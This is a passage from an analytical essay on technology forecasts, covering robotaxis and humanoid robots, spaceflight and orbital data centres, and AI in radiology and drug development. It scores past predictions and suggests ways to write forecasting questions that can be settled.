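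That is very fast for hardware. Brooks says launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year over eight years, which he calls very high for any complex technology. At that rate, driverless cars would make only about 1.9% of trips at the end of 2030. The comparison is a little unfair, because a service can grow faster when it starts from almost nothing. The 20% could also come from a few large cities with many trips each, rather than from fifty cities, so LEAP's experts and Brooks could both be right.

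Forecasts for humanoid robots are even further apart. Brooks quotes the head of a humanoid robot company who predicted that the robots would be in 10% of US households, or roughly 13 million homes, by 2030. A company Brooks founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, but those are far simpler.

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to be near unless someone invents new mechanical systems for them. He thinks companies are training robots on the wrong data because they teach them what movements look like and neglect the forces involved. A robot has to control those forces to lift a person or catch a slipping cup.

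In January 2026, Brooks said that humanoid robots ran for only minutes on a battery, couldn't recharge themselves and needed help to get up after a fall. He also said that a human remotely operated the robots whenever companies had them handle objects in in-person demonstrations. Some makers agree that expectations are too high. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a failed handheld computer from the 1990s. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also built and sold thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies.

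His forecast will be hard to score because he says dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic, and he gives no threshold. He could have based one on his own examples, such as grasping an object the robot can't see or handling several small objects in one hand.

Robot makers' sales targets have a similar weakness. Brooks expects companies to keep using the word "humanoid" for robots with wheels, suction cups or three arms. A company could then reach a target for humanoid deliveries without selling any robots that walk. A useful target would specify what the robot does, where it works and how many people supervise it.

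### Why machines take longer than software

Brooks (2026) writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a company can put a program on thousands of existing computers for almost nothing, but it has to build, charge, clean and repair every self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost four decades later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

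He also claims that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. Recent AI is a strong counterexample, given how fast the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown since ChatGPT appeared. But that growth doesn't show that robots will spread as fast, because these companies' customers already had the computers and phones they needed to use AI.

Physical machines also have to handle rare situations. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could follow the rule of treating a dark junction as if it had stop signs, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars blocked junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

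So the cars mostly drove adequately, but there were too few people to help them. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help once an hour. If the requests are evenly spread, about 17 people can handle them. If a power cut makes each car ask ten times an hour, the company suddenly needs about 170. Ordinary taxis don't have this problem, because each one has a driver to deal with trouble.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts, so they can cross junctions with less delay when the traffic lights are out. Waymo can send such a fix to every car at once, which is an advantage over human drivers. But the update removes some of the human checks the company had added for safety, and it deals only with power cuts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars caused traffic jams lasting hours as crowds drove to see fireworks.

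Smaller surprises also cause trouble for self-driving cars. In November 2025 Brooks saw an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, a problem a person would have seen at once. He stood in the way, and the car tried twice more before it turned round, probably on a remote worker's instructions.

Evidence of safety takes a long time to collect because serious accidents are rare. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and about 35,000 people die on US roads, or one per 85 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before its owner could be 95% confident that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A major change to the cars would make the earlier miles weaker evidence.

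A single accident can also end a service. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

Humanoid robots have a safety problem that cars don't. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to the motors. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so the button could make it fall on the person who pressed it. Lighter robots would do less harm if they fell, but they couldn't support an old person who needs help getting out of bed.

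Companies also have to obtain vehicles. When Jaguar stopped supplying cars to Waymo in 2025, Waymo arranged to build 2,000 more in Arizona with the manufacturer Magna and prepared a new model with the Chinese company Geely.

Self-driving car services also need permission, which different authorities can give or withhold. Tesla apparently couldn't get permits for even a supervised service in the six cities Musk named. Waymo's cars could carry passengers at San Jose airport while its San Francisco airport service was still experimental, with a person in the front seat. Even with permission, a service may not grow steadily. Waymo cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

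These obstacles make the next year or so easier to forecast. A company has to get vehicles, staff and permits before it can open in a city, and outsiders can see much of that preparation. If a city is missing from Waymo's published plans, it probably won't have a Waymo service within a year. Forecasters had no comparable warning of the mathematical proofs of 2026.

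## Forecasts of spaceflight and of AI in space

Spaceflight companies also prepare in public. Outsiders can watch engineers test a rocket for years before it carries anyone, yet companies and governments have missed most of their boldest dates by years. The spaceflight table that Brooks published in January 2018 was largely a reply to such dates. His own were usually later, and events have mostly been later still:

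| Event | His prediction | Official date in early 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reach orbit on a US rocket | by 2021 | 2018 | SpaceX, 2020 |
| A second US company does it | by 2022 | 2018 | Boeing, June 2024 |
| Two customers fly round the Moon | not before 2020 | late 2018 | customer cancelled in 2024 |
| Sub-orbital tourist flights every week | not before 2022, by 2026 | none listed | about seven flights in the best years |
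| Regular paid orbital flights | not before 2027 | none listed | settled early as right |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later use | not before 2026 | 2022 | not launched by 2026 |
| People on Mars use that cargo | not before 2032 | none listed | open |

The forecast of weekly tourist flights, short trips to the edge of space and back, is a clear miss. In January 2026 Brooks thought such flights were starting to look plausible for 2028, because Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had flown seven times in 2025, was aiming for one flight a week, and in his view usually came close to doing what it said it would. At the end of that month Blue Origin paused the flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon. Virgin Galactic, the only other company in the business, had not flown since June 2024.

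Brooks's verdict on paid orbital flights is more debatable, because he never defined "regular". The company Axiom took passengers to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025, which is regular in the ordinary sense. Brooks objects that most of the passengers were astronauts from foreign space agencies, not tourists. Axiom flew nobody in 2026, so he is probably right, but a threshold such as "at least four flights a year" would have made the forecast easier to judge.

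Another gap in the wording is that the prediction mentioned only the launch, so Boeing's flight counts even though its Starliner capsule returned from the space station without the two astronauts it had carried there. They came home in a SpaceX capsule nine months later than planned.

The biggest success of the period, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, isn't in the table. The rocket had flown 46 times in the eight years before 2018, and by January 2026 its total was 582, so it flew nearly twelve times as often in the second eight years. About half of the launches were for SpaceX itself, mainly to build its satellite internet network, so the company didn't have to wait for outside customers. Brooks admits that he didn't foresee this growth. He was mostly responding to other people's promises, and his list doesn't include misses on subjects it leaves out.

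Falcon 9 also already worked in 2018, whereas Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX wants to send to the Moon and Mars, was still a plan. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) recounts that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, a decade after Elon Musk unveiled it. It released its satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

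In November 2024, SpaceX's president said she would "not be surprised" by 400 Starship launches in the next four years. To reach 400 by November 2028, SpaceX would have to launch Starship three to four times a week from October 2026, which is about the rate Falcon 9 reached after 16 years. Her statement wasn't strictly a prediction, so a lower total wouldn't prove it wrong.

### Targets that recede

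Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Futurism's *NASA Cancels Moon Landing Mission* traces the programme's landing date from a 2019 promise by the US vice president to the two attempts now planned for 2028. The sequence of Mars dates comes from Planet Earth and Beyond's *SpaceX Scrubs 2026 Starship Mars Mission*, a blog post very hostile to Musk, though Brooks confirms the first date.

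| Mission | Announced | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts land on the Moon | 2019 | 2024 |
| | February 2026 | early 2028, and again late that year |
| | October 2026 | by the end of 2028 |
| Starship takes cargo to Mars | by January 2018 | 2022 |
| | after the 2022 date failed | 2024 |
| | August 2025 | late 2026 |
| | December 2025 | 2026 attempt dropped |

Forecasters in this field rarely give odds, but Musk put the chance of the 2026 Mars flight at "50/50". In August 2025 he spoke of a "slight chance", and in a podcast recorded that December he called the mission "a distraction". ARY News' *SpaceX Mission Mars targets late 2026 for first uncrewed Starship landing* (2026) still reported the even odds in January. In June, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still projected that the whole fleet would leave that year. Old forecasts stay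 in circulation, so anyone collecting them has to check when each one was made.

To compare such histories, divide the number of years a target has moved by the number of years since the announcement. NASA's landing moved four years, from 2024 to 2028, in the seven years from 2019 to 2026, a slip of 0.57 years per year. Starship cargo can't now land on Mars before 2029. That is seven years after the original date, over the eight years since 2018, or a slip of 0.88. If a slip continues at the same rate, the wait is

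> years to wait = years left on the schedule ÷ (1 − slip per year)

For the Moon landing that is 2 ÷ 0.43, or nearly five years, which gives 2031. With a slip of 1, the target date moves back by a year every year, so the formula has no answer and the schedule is almost no help in predicting when the event will happen. The median date for an unpredictable event can move back like this without any error, but in a project schedule it indicates a mistake, because the people who write the schedule claim to know how much work remains.

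The rate can change, and projects that are nearly finished tend to slip by less. NASA had already delayed Artemis II, which sent four astronauts round the Moon, to April 2026 when it brought the launch forward to February. A hydrogen leak and a fault in the helium system then delayed it by about two months, to the beginning of April.

### A base rate for 2029

The official dates above include five firm commitments: two companies' first crewed flights, the trip round the Moon, the Mars cargo and the Moon landing. All five dates were missed. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives one success in seven, or about 14%. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an ambitious space project will meet a date set several years ahead.

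The true rate for all space projects is probably higher. These five are well known partly because they were so ambitious, and two of them were the same kind of capsule built for the same customer. The US Government Accountability Office, which assesses NASA's major projects every year, covers a much broader sample. A forecaster who has its figures should prefer them to these five cases.

Forecasters can also use a base rate to adjust the target date. A target of 2029 set in 2026 is three years away. At the Moon programme's slip of 0.57, the wait becomes seven years, which gives 2033. At the Mars rate of 0.88, it becomes about 24 years, but that figure is too unreliable to take literally because the formula is very sensitive when the slip is close to 1. A forecaster might use 2033 as a first estimate for an untried system, and an earlier date if the hardware already flies. This corrects for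 the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

### Why dates in space move in jumps

The most fuel-efficient route to Mars opens once every 26 months and stays open for about a month, according to Space Daily. A five-week launch delay can therefore make a rocket reach Mars more than two years late. After the November 2026 window, the next ones open around January 2029 and March 2031.

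That leaves one more chance to land cargo on Mars by the end of 2029. Musk's suggestion that people might leave as early as 2029 depended on cargo launched in the 2026 window arriving safely. People can't leave before 2031 unless SpaceX sends them in the same window as its first cargo. Brooks now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 or settle there before 2050.

A forecaster's probability curve for Mars landings should rise in steps, one for each window. The usual shortcut when scoring dates is to join two stated points with a straight line, which assigns some probability to landings in years when nothing can arrive.

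The Moon has no such long gaps, but a landing needs many things to work in sequence. SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship that uses most of its fuel to reach Earth orbit, so other Starships have to refill it there. Brooks reports estimates of from 14 to more than 20 launches for one landing. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* notes that the fuel boils away unless it stays extremely cold, and that by April 2026 no spacecraft had passed such fuel to another. NASA also wants each lander to touch down on the Moon and take off again without a crew before it carries one.

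In February 2026 NASA's safety advisers objected to the number of "firsts" in a single mission. CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays* describes how, two days later, NASA changed Artemis III from the planned first landing to a rehearsal in Earth orbit. Astronauts will practise docking with the landers during the flight. The extra flight makes a landing safer but adds another step that could be delayed. NASA first hoped to fly it by mid-2027, then told Congress in April that the lander companies would be ready in late 2027.

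By September, Artemis III was about three months behind schedule. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) quotes an email in which Jared Isaacman, NASA's head, called a summer 2027 launch the "best-case scenario". A best case is earlier than the median forecast, so readers who record only "summer 2027" will expect the flight too soon.

NASA has two landers in development, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin, and won't choose between them until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). If each has a 40% chance of being ready by the end of 2028, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. But both depend on the same NASA rocket and crew capsule, and a second lander doesn't reduce the risk that those won't be ready. If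 the rocket and capsule have an 80% chance of being ready, the overall chance falls to 51%.

The landers also have weak points. On 28 May 2026 one of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets exploded during a test and almost completely destroyed its launch site. Scientific American reports that leaked documents gave September 2028 as the date for a crewed landing with Starship. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks launches, expects Starship to work, but not "as quickly as some of SpaceX's fans think". The rocket engineer George Sowers worries about Starship's engine failures and the repeated refuelling, but neither he nor McDowell gives a date or a probability.

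Governments can also change their priorities. As of January 2026, the first part of Gateway, a planned space station orbiting the Moon, was due to launch in 2027. Within months NASA had set the station aside in favour of a base on the Moon's surface, so a forecaster who knew everything about Gateway's engineering could still have been wrong. Another NASA decision, to reopen the competition to land its astronauts on the Moon, led Blue Origin to stop its tourist flights.

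Political pressure can speed up a programme as well as derail it. China plans its first crewed lunar landing by 2030, according to The News International's *NASA restructures Artemis mission, pushing first lunar landing to 2028*, and Isaacman cites that competition as a reason to move faster. This pressure explains why NASA keeps setting early dates, but it doesn't make NASA more likely to meet them.

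### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to run AI computers on satellites, where solar panels get far more sunlight than on the ground. In June 2026 Musk forecast that data centres in space would take two to three years, which means mid-2028 to mid-2029. The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) describes a satellite 70 metres across with 150 kilowatts of computing power. Matching a 100-megawatt data centre would take nearly 700 of them.

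In August he gave a more specific schedule, with the first satellites carrying Nvidia's AI chips launching in the last quarter of 2027 and reaching "significant scale" in 2028, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX To Put Nvidia AI Chips In Orbit*. SpaceX had previously said it would start in 2028. The earlier date could reflect real progress, but SpaceX can announce a date without having made any, and it has yet to fly the satellite.

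SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In its filing for a share sale, it warned that orbital AI computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The warning is weaker evidence against Musk than it looks, because US law requires companies to list such risks and listing them protects companies from lawsuits. SpaceX would probably have included a similar warning even if its engineers were confident.

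Google has launched hardware too, though on a much smaller scale. The first satellite in its Project Suncatcher, launched on 1 October 2026, carries four of its AI chips and has about one kilowatt of solar power. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the satellite will run experiments for a year. Two more satellites are to follow in 2027 to test laser links. The Next Web had earlier given "early 2027" for that pair, so the date is now slightly less specific.

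Google's forecast for a useful system is later. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports that Google thinks computing in orbit could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to about $200 a kilogram. Current prices are between $1,500 and $2,900. To reach $200 in nine years, they would have to fall by 20% to 26% every year and be at roughly $770 to $1,190 by 2029. Outsiders can use that range to check the forecast in 2029, though imperfectly, because SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost while charging everyone else more.

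These are the main claims about space that will come due by the end of 2029:

| Claim | Made by | Deadline | Can a judge settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellites with Nvidia's AI chips | Musk, August 2026 | end of 2027 | yes, from launch records |
| Two Google satellites test laser links | Google | end of 2027 | yes, if Google publishes results |
| Orbital computing at "significant scale" | Musk, August 2026 | end of 2028 | no, because it has no threshold |
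| Astronauts land on the Moon | NASA | end of 2028 | yes |
| Data centres in space | Musk, June 2026 | mid-2029 | only after someone defines "data centre" |

None of these forecasts comes with a probability. *Google's Next AI Data Center Might Be in Outer Space*, in Entrepreneur, reports that experts say data centres in orbit are still years from commercial viability, which could mean three years or thirty. A question writer could make this claim usable by asking whether any company will sell at least one megawatt of computing from orbit to outside customers by 31 December 2029. That would take only seven satellites of SpaceX's design, so the question would test whether the business exists without requiring a huge fleet.

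Forecasts that give a date for autonomous spacecraft are even scarcer, and "autonomous" needs a definition as much as "driverless" does. Rovers on Mars already steer around rocks by themselves, but people on Earth choose where they go. The clearest test may be SpaceX's idea of sending Tesla's humanoid robots to Mars. Operators have guided the robots' hands in demonstrations on Earth, but they couldn't do this in real time on Mars because a radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to get there.

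## Forecasts of AI in medicine

The best-known forecast of AI in medicine came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. As quoted by MRIquestions, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), though he allowed that it might take ten (by 2026).

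Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from his advice to stop training people to do it. Hinton was an expert on what AI could learn to do, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond.

### The advice about jobs

The advice turned out badly. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of US radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. An economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%. Both figures show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

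Radiologists' pay rose too. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts their average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over those years, so inflation probably accounts for most of the increase. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites another survey that puts the 2025 average at $571,000.

Radiology training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists. That doctor would have found a shortage of radiologists. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

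Radiologists last became faster in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change, radiologists at Vancouver General were 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that Americans' use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. A forecaster in 2016 could have used this precedent to predict that demand for imaging would keep growing. One case is weak evidence, but the prediction would have been correct, as caseloads grew by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

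The job figures don't show how much of the work AI could do, because US rules protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The head of New York City's public hospitals, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, claims that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". The article disputes this, but if he is even partly right, Hinton was wrong more about law and demand than about technology.

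### The prediction about images

The prediction about images is harder to grade because Hinton didn't specify which images, or whether he meant performance on a test or in a hospital. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. However, most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Mousa found that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans Americans have.

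Hinton gave no percentage, so his forecast is scored here assuming that "completely obvious" means 95%. If the question was whether AI would beat radiologists at finding one disease on test images by 2021, it did, and his Brier score is 0.0025, almost perfect. If the question was whether AI would read the ordinary mix of hospital scans better than radiologists by then, it did not, and his score is 0.90, close to the worst possible. The broader question is fairer to the people who heard him, since AI that could find only one disease, such as pneumonia, would not be a reason to stop training radiologists.

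Hinton has since partly retreated from his forecast. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. Cheaper readings had led to more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting images.

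That student wasn't typical of hospital radiologists. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. But the study is old, and a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides interpret images. AI could threaten those jobs sooner.

Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all scan reading eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases, but this time he gave no date. He remembers predicting that radiologists would stop reading scans in about five years, a stronger claim than the one he made in 2016.

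### How long a drug takes

Drug forecasts are easier to check because nearly every new drug passes through the same stages. A company first chooses a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, then finds or designs a molecule that acts on it. It tests the molecule in cells and animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, typically in about 50 people. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, in a few hundred people. Phase 3 trials test it in a larger group, often several times larger, before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it.

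Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated how long each stage takes and how many drugs survive it, using data from 2000 to 2018. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives newer success rates, from almost 11,000 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. Adding up the durations and multiplying the success rates gives the following:

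| Stage | Months from its start to approval | Typical latest start for approval by the end of 2029 | Chance of approval (Sertkaya and colleagues) | Chance of approval (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 117 | March 2020 | 8.5% | not given |
| Phase 1 | 86 | November 2022 | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 69 | March 2024 | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Phase 3 | 42 | June 2026 | 57.8% | 50.5% |
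| FDA review | 16 | August 2028 | 88.3% | 91.8% |

A drug that hadn't entered phase 3 by the middle of 2026 therefore probably won't be approved by the end of 2029. On average, drugs for infections take about 37 months from the start of phase 3 to approval, and drugs for the brain and nervous system take about 52. The FDA also approves some drugs on phase 2 results alone, but a forecaster who expects this for a particular drug should be able to explain why.

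This makes drug approvals by 2029 depend unusually little on future AI progress. Even if a much better AI system designed a perfect molecule in early 2027, the company would still have to test it in people, and at the usual pace approval would come in 2034 at the earliest.

### Does faster discovery shorten the whole process?

AI has saved the most time before human trials begin. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from identifying a target to having an optimised molecule for its lung drug rentosertib, compared with the usual four to five years. Discovery and trials together normally take almost twelve years, so saving about three years shortens the process by only about a quarter.

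AI could also help by producing drugs that fail less often. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. Of those with results, 21 of 24 succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 68% to 97% for phase 1 and 12% to 74% for phase 2.

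Experts disagree about what these numbers mean. *Digital Alchemy* compares the phase 1 success rate with a historical range of 40% to 65% and concludes that AI significantly improves a new drug's chances. If a phase 1 success rate of 87.5% held up and Chancellor's rates for later stages stayed the same, a drug's chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 12.4%.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a more cautious explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems able to predict. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and there the AI drugs have done about as well as others. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* adds an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on well-understood biology and use chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems.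 Comparing them with all drugs may therefore overstate AI's advantage.

In Chancellor's history of success rates, phase 1 success across the industry fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, largely because companies began using these trials to drop drugs that seemed unlikely to help patients. A high phase 1 rate can therefore mean that a company has better drugs, or that it is slower to give up on weak ones. A small company with only one or two drugs has a strong reason to continue testing them.

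The cautious side has the better case on present evidence, since most drugs that reach phase 2 fail there and no one has yet shown that AI can prevent this. The optimists' best reply comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. That would speed up recruitment, but it wouldn't help much when the disease progresses slowly, because doctors must still wait to see whether patients stay well.

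### Drugs with names and dates

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, expected Isomorphic's first drugs to be in trials by the end of that year. The company missed that date, and a year later the target was the end of 2026. Two announcements are too few to establish a pattern. The forecast is easy to check because companies register their trials publicly. A drug that entered phase 1 at the end of 2026 and moved at the average pace would reach approval in early 2034.

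Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is much further along. AI helped to choose its target as well as design the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and those on higher doses did better. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less, according to the trial's 2025 report in *Nature Medicine*. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is encouraging but the benefit could easily shrink in a larger trial.

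Respiratory drugs take about 48 months from the start of phase 3 to approval. At that pace, rentosertib would have had to start phase 3 in January 2026 to reach US approval by the end of 2029. A start in January 2027 would lead to approval around December 2030. Chinese regulators could move at a different speed, so a forecasting question about rentosertib's approval should specify the country.

Reviews disagree on when the phase 2a trial took place. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that it finished in 2023, while *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the drug entered that phase in 2024. A question writer should rely on the trial registry for the dates.

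Other AI drugs have failed or been dropped. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that development of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and Sumitomo, ended after phase 1 despite a good safety record. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists further setbacks from 2023 and 2024. Recursion reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work well. About six in seven drugs that enter phase 2 are never approved, so these failures are no worse than the base rate would predict.

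Whether an AI-designed drug wins approval by the end of 2029 may depend mainly on what counts as AI-designed. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced successful phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that came from the software company Schrödinger's work with Nimbus Therapeutics. Their method relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. If that counts as AI design, approval by the deadline is very likely, because around nine in ten drugs that reach FDA review are approved. If AI must also have chosen the drug's target, as it did for rentosertib, approval by then is much less likely.

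### LEAP's forecast for 2040

The median forecast from LEAP's experts is that AI-discovered drugs will account for 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. This forecast depends even more on the definition. Because it is for the share of sales rather than the number of new drugs, one very popular medicine could decide the result. The public's median was 15%. The most optimistic quarter of the experts expected at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

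Some of that disagreement may be about what counts as AI drug discovery. Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules and vaccines that AI discovered, existing drugs for which AI found a new use, and drugs aimed at targets that AI identified. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label whether AI only helped find a first promising molecule or drove the whole discovery process. By 2040 nearly every drug company will probably use AI somewhere, so the share could be close to 100% under a loose enough definition, but might stay below 10% under a strict one even if AI had transformed the field.

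Forecasters can check progress before 2040, because drugs approved that year will typically have entered phase 1 in about 2033. If AI-discovered drugs succeed as often as others and sell equally well, they would have to make up about 25% of the drugs entering trials in 2033. If they succeed twice as often, about 14% would be enough.

Company leaders have made far bolder forecasts. In April 2025 Hassabis told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease within the next decade or so. Amodei predicted in his essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That period begins only when "powerful AI" arrives, so if that happened in early 2027, as Anthropic has forecast, it would end between 2032 and 2037.

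Neither claim can be scored until a judge decides whether a treatment that controls a disease for life counts as a cure, and whether people must actually receive it. Amodei's claim also requires an estimate of how much biologists would have discovered without AI. The usual pace of drug development still provides a useful check on Hassabis's claim. A drug approved by the end of 2035 would normally enter human trials by November 2028. If trial registries don't show a large increase in promising drugs by 2029, across many diseases that doctors can't yet cure, his ten-year timeline will look unachievable unless trials have become much faster.

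### Diagnosis and clinical use by 2029

A forecast that AI will diagnose a disease by 2029 could mean that it will do well on a test, help patients in a trial, get a regulator's clearance or become routine, so forecasters should specify which they mean. For example, the FDA approved earlier software for reading mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer, in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. A forecast in 1998 that its use would become routine within 12 years would have been right.

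However, patients gained little. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018. The software had seemed to help in earlier experiments, so neither those results nor its wide adoption showed whether it worked in practice.

Newer AI has better evidence behind it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read it. In the 2025 results, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Results reported in 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, 1.55 per thousand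 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse.

The MASAI trial supports forecasts that screening programmes will use AI to save radiologists' time by 2029. It gives weaker support to forecasts that AI will read scans without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The trial covered one kind of scan in one country, so hospitals elsewhere may get different results.

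Clearances are the easiest of these events to forecast. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. The agency authorised 331 in 2025 and an average of 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. These rates would bring the total to between about 2,500 and 2,750 by the end of 2029, which is a good baseline. A forecasting question should specify which list it uses, because IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a count of 1,451 for the end of 2025.

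A large number of clearances is weak evidence that patients benefit. About 96% of the devices went through a streamlined process, and Mousa explains that makers of software that assists a doctor need only show that it matches tools already on sale. Software that works without a doctor must meet a much higher standard. One of the few such products, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, but only in adults not already diagnosed with that damage and only if the photographs are sharp enough.

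A more informative question would be whether, by 31 December 2029, the FDA will clear software to issue complete chest X-ray reports without a physician. A second could be whether Medicare will pay for those reports. Insurers would also matter, since many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed.

Routine use is harder to measure. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, but that figure includes doctors who use it once a month as well as those who use it on every scan. A forecast should give the share of scans on which AI affects the reading, if that data can be collected. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to test or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success, so wide use by 2029 wouldn't necessarily mean satisfied users.

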